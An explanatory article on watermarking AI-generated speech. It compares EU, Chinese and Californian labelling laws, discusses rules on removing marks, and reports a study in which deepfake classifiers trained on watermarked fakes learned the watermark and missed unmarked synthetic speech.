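Missing marks are harder to fix than missing detectors. A copied film kept its watermark even when it played on a machine without a detector, so a licensed player could still mute it later. More detectors would have helped the film studios, but they can't help with speech from a generator that doesn't mark its output, because there is no mark to find.

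An open model also spreads more easily than a disc player because it costs almost nothing to copy and never wears out. Somebody had to manufacture and sell even a $40 media player.

Speech companies have one advantage over the studios because some listeners want to check for marks. People did not buy Blu-ray players for the Cinavia detector, but a bank or a worried parent might gladly use a speech detector if it were easy to find. Checking could therefore spread without being required. The same is not true of marking, because someone making a deceptive clip chooses the generator and does not want a mark.

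### What the three laws require

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025. The main duties under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) began on 2 August 2026.

| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must mark | Providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio | Online services that generate content with AI | Providers of AI systems with over 1 million monthly visitors or users |
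| What audio must carry | A machine-readable mark | A label in the metadata and, for some services, an audible notice | A hidden disclosure of the provider, system, time and a unique identifier |
| How robust it must be | Robust as far as technically feasible | Not specified in the measures | "Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible |
| Penalty for not marking | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Left to other laws | $5,000 per violation, with each day a new violation |
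| Penalty for removing a mark | None in Article 50 | Removal banned, with penalties left to other laws | None for ordinary users |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to give existing products more time to comply. The change took effect on 27 July, six days before the August deadline. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), systems already on the market had until 2 December, while new ones had to comply at once. Both groups are now bound, though the trade association FEDIL notes that companies need not go back and label content published before the August deadline.

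Article 50 does not name a technology, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, does. Companies can sign it voluntarily to demonstrate compliance, though signing is not conclusive proof. Signatories must normally mark audio in two layers, with signed metadata and an inaudible watermark, because the drafters concluded that no single technique yet meets all the Act's requirements. A company may use one layer if it can prove that this works at least as well.

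The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the code's section on marking, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Resemble AI. ElevenLabs was not on the list in September, but Article 50 applies to companies whether or not they sign. OpenAI's help page lists only SynthID for audio. Unless OpenAI can show that this watermark is good enough alone, it will need to add signed metadata to meet the code.

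The code also requires signatories to offer free detectors, and to let journalists, researchers and fact-checkers use them without limits on volume. A signatory that replaces its detector must ensure the new one can read old marks. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together to some extent, for example through a shared service or a public signal that shows which detector to use. This should reduce the need to try one website after another.

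China puts more weight on labels that people can hear. Services covered by its rules on synthetic media must put a spoken notice or a sound signal at the beginning, middle or end of a clip, or show a notice in the app. Listeners can hear an audio notice without a detector, but anyone can remove it with ordinary editing software. A service can also provide a version without the notice if a user asks for one, as long as it explains the user's duty to label the clip and keeps logs for at least six months.

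The hidden label goes in the metadata, while the Chinese central government only encourages watermarks. A Chinese speech service could therefore comply with the measures and still produce clips that carry no hidden mark once an upload deletes the metadata. Platforms must check for these labels and warn viewers. If a platform finds no label but detects signs of synthesis, it must describe the content as suspected AI. A mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025, accompanies the measures, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025).

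California's law has a threshold of a million monthly visitors or users, which leaves out small voice-cloning sites, and a fraudster needs only one of them. The law also requires a hidden disclosure of the provider's name, the system's version, the date and an identifier. These won't fit in the 16 or 32 bits that most speech watermarks can hold, but the law lets the disclosure link to a permanent website that gives them. The soft bindings described earlier would be one way to do this.

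### How far the laws reach open models

In the EU, the duty to mark falls on providers of AI systems. A developer that releases only a model can choose to sign the code, which encourages model makers that sign to build the watermark in. A built-in watermark would help companies that turn an open model into a product, since they would otherwise have to add a mark themselves. It would do little about someone who runs an old model at home and posts the result.

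China's measures apply to that person when they publish. Anyone who posts synthetic content through an online platform must declare it and use the platform's labelling tools. A dishonest user will not declare it, so the platform has to recognise the speech without help.

From 1 January 2027, California will bar websites that offer AI models for download from knowingly providing a generative system that does not place the required disclosures. This rule targets the gap more directly than Article 50 or the Chinese measures do. Yet Chatterbox, which marks by default, might satisfy it even though users can switch the mark off. It is also unclear whether the rule covers models from developers too small to have a marking duty of their own. Copies that people have already downloaded will continue to work.

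### What counts as robust

The European code lists ordinary processing that marks should survive "to the extent technically feasible". For audio, this includes compression, noise removal, voice enhancement, changes of pitch and speed, and playing a clip aloud and re-recording it. Several of these, including pitch changes and noise removal, defeated most of the marks in the removal tests.

Under the code, a company's marks are assessed together, so one layer may make up for the weakness of another. This helps very little with damaged audio, because the processing that damages it also breaks the link to the signed metadata. Detection then depends almost entirely on the watermark.

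The code also does not set a minimum detection rate or a maximum false-positive rate. Until regulators recognise common benchmarks, companies may rely on their own tests, which market authorities can review. Two companies could both report 99% detection even if one tested its marks after light compression and the other after several codecs in a row.

California's phrase "extraordinarily difficult to remove" sounds stricter, but it too applies only as far as technically feasible, so its meaning will depend on what the best marks can do. Without that limit, it would exclude most of the speech watermarks that researchers have tested. If a company's mark doesn't survive neural codecs that Juvela's mark usually survives, the company may find it increasingly hard to argue that nothing better is possible, although it could point out that Juvela's mark was weak against echoes.

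The penalties for noncompliance also differ. One continuing violation in California would cost about $1.8 million a year, which a large AI company could easily afford. The maximum European fine for a company with worldwide turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million.

### Removing a mark

Most of these duties fall on companies that make or distribute AI content, not on the person who removes a mark. China is the exception, because its measures forbid any organisation or individual to maliciously delete, alter, fabricate or hide a label, or to supply tools for doing so. The ban on fabrication would apply to someone who put a false AI label on a genuine recording. The measures set no penalty themselves and leave regulators to use other laws.

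Signatories to the European code must forbid users to tamper with metadata, but the code does not require them to forbid tampering with watermarks. Developers of open-source systems need only advise users against tampering. Signatories also agree not to sell or promote tools "whose purpose is to circumvent" either kind of mark. That promise does not cover denoisers and low-bitrate codecs, which remove marks but have other purposes.

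Starting in 2027, large platforms in California may not knowingly strip standard provenance data, as far as technically feasible, and each violation will cost them $5,000. The Act contains no penalty for a user who removes a mark before uploading a clip.

Music companies had more legal protection. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the RIAA invoked against Felten's team, bans trading in tools designed mainly to get around copy protection. It separately bans removing information that identifies a work or its owner when the remover has reason to know that this will help someone infringe copyright. The injured party can claim $2,500 to $25,000 for each removal. Wilful violations for profit are crimes, with up to five years in prison for a first offence.

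That law would rarely help with AI speech, because it protects copyright. A fraudster who writes a script, has a cloned voice read it and removes the watermark may not be infringing anyone's copyright. The main victim is the person deceived, and fraud is already illegal whether or not the clip ever had a mark. A specific penalty for removal would matter more for misleading clips that break no other law.

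A broad ban could also discourage researchers from testing marks, as the threat against Felten's team did in 2001. The European code reduces this risk by exempting security audits and research from its rule on metadata.

### How marking can mislead classifiers

When synthetic speech has no mark, a classifier is one of the few ways left to recognise it. But compulsory marking could make classifiers worse. In recent recordings, much of the synthetic speech may carry a watermark while almost none of the human speech does. A classifier trained on those recordings can learn to recognise the watermark instead of the flaws of synthetic speech.

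Müller and Debus's experiment with Perth showed how this can make genuine recordings look fake. It also showed that a classifier trained on marked fakes can miss unmarked ones. The table compares their two classifiers by equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common.

| Test recordings | Trained on unmarked fakes | Trained on marked fakes |
|---|---|---|
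| Fakes marked, real speech unmarked | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| No marks | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| Real speech marked, fakes unmarked | 16.4% | 74.6% |

A customer who tested only marked fakes would think the second classifier was far better than the first. Without the marks, it made more than twice as many errors. At its normal threshold, it missed 80% of unmarked fakes, compared with 37% for the first. When only the real speech was marked, the second classifier did worse than guessing.

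Two other classifier designs relied on the mark in the same way. The weakness also appeared on two other collections of unmarked recordings, where the classifier trained on marked fakes had error rates about nine percentage points higher than the one trained without marks.

The commercial detector in the study had only part of this problem. Perth made it flag more genuine recordings as fake, but it still caught nearly all the fakes, with or without a mark. Müller and Debus attribute its success in catching fakes to its much larger training set, from which it learned to recognise synthesis as well as the mark.

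Müller is affiliated with Resemble AI, which sells both watermarks and classifiers, and Ahmed presents the finding as a reason to buy both from one company. That commercial interest doesn't weaken the main experiment, because the two classifiers differed only in whether the fake speech they were trained on carried the mark. Competitors can also use the remedy, which is to train on real and fake speech, each with and without the Perth mark. This brought error rates on the two other collections back down to about those of the classifier trained without marks.

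The remedy may be harder to apply with SynthID. Anyone can add Perth or AudioSeal to human speech, but Google has not released an embedder for SynthID's audio mark. An independent vendor might instead have to leave marked clips out of its training data, and finding them in a large collection would be slow because Google's public detector has daily limits.

From 2028, California will require new phones and voice recorders to add a hidden disclosure to recordings by default, as far as technically feasible. If manufacturers put the disclosure in the sound rather than the metadata, a classifier could learn to treat it as a sign of real speech, and so accept a synthetic voice that someone had played aloud and recorded on a phone.
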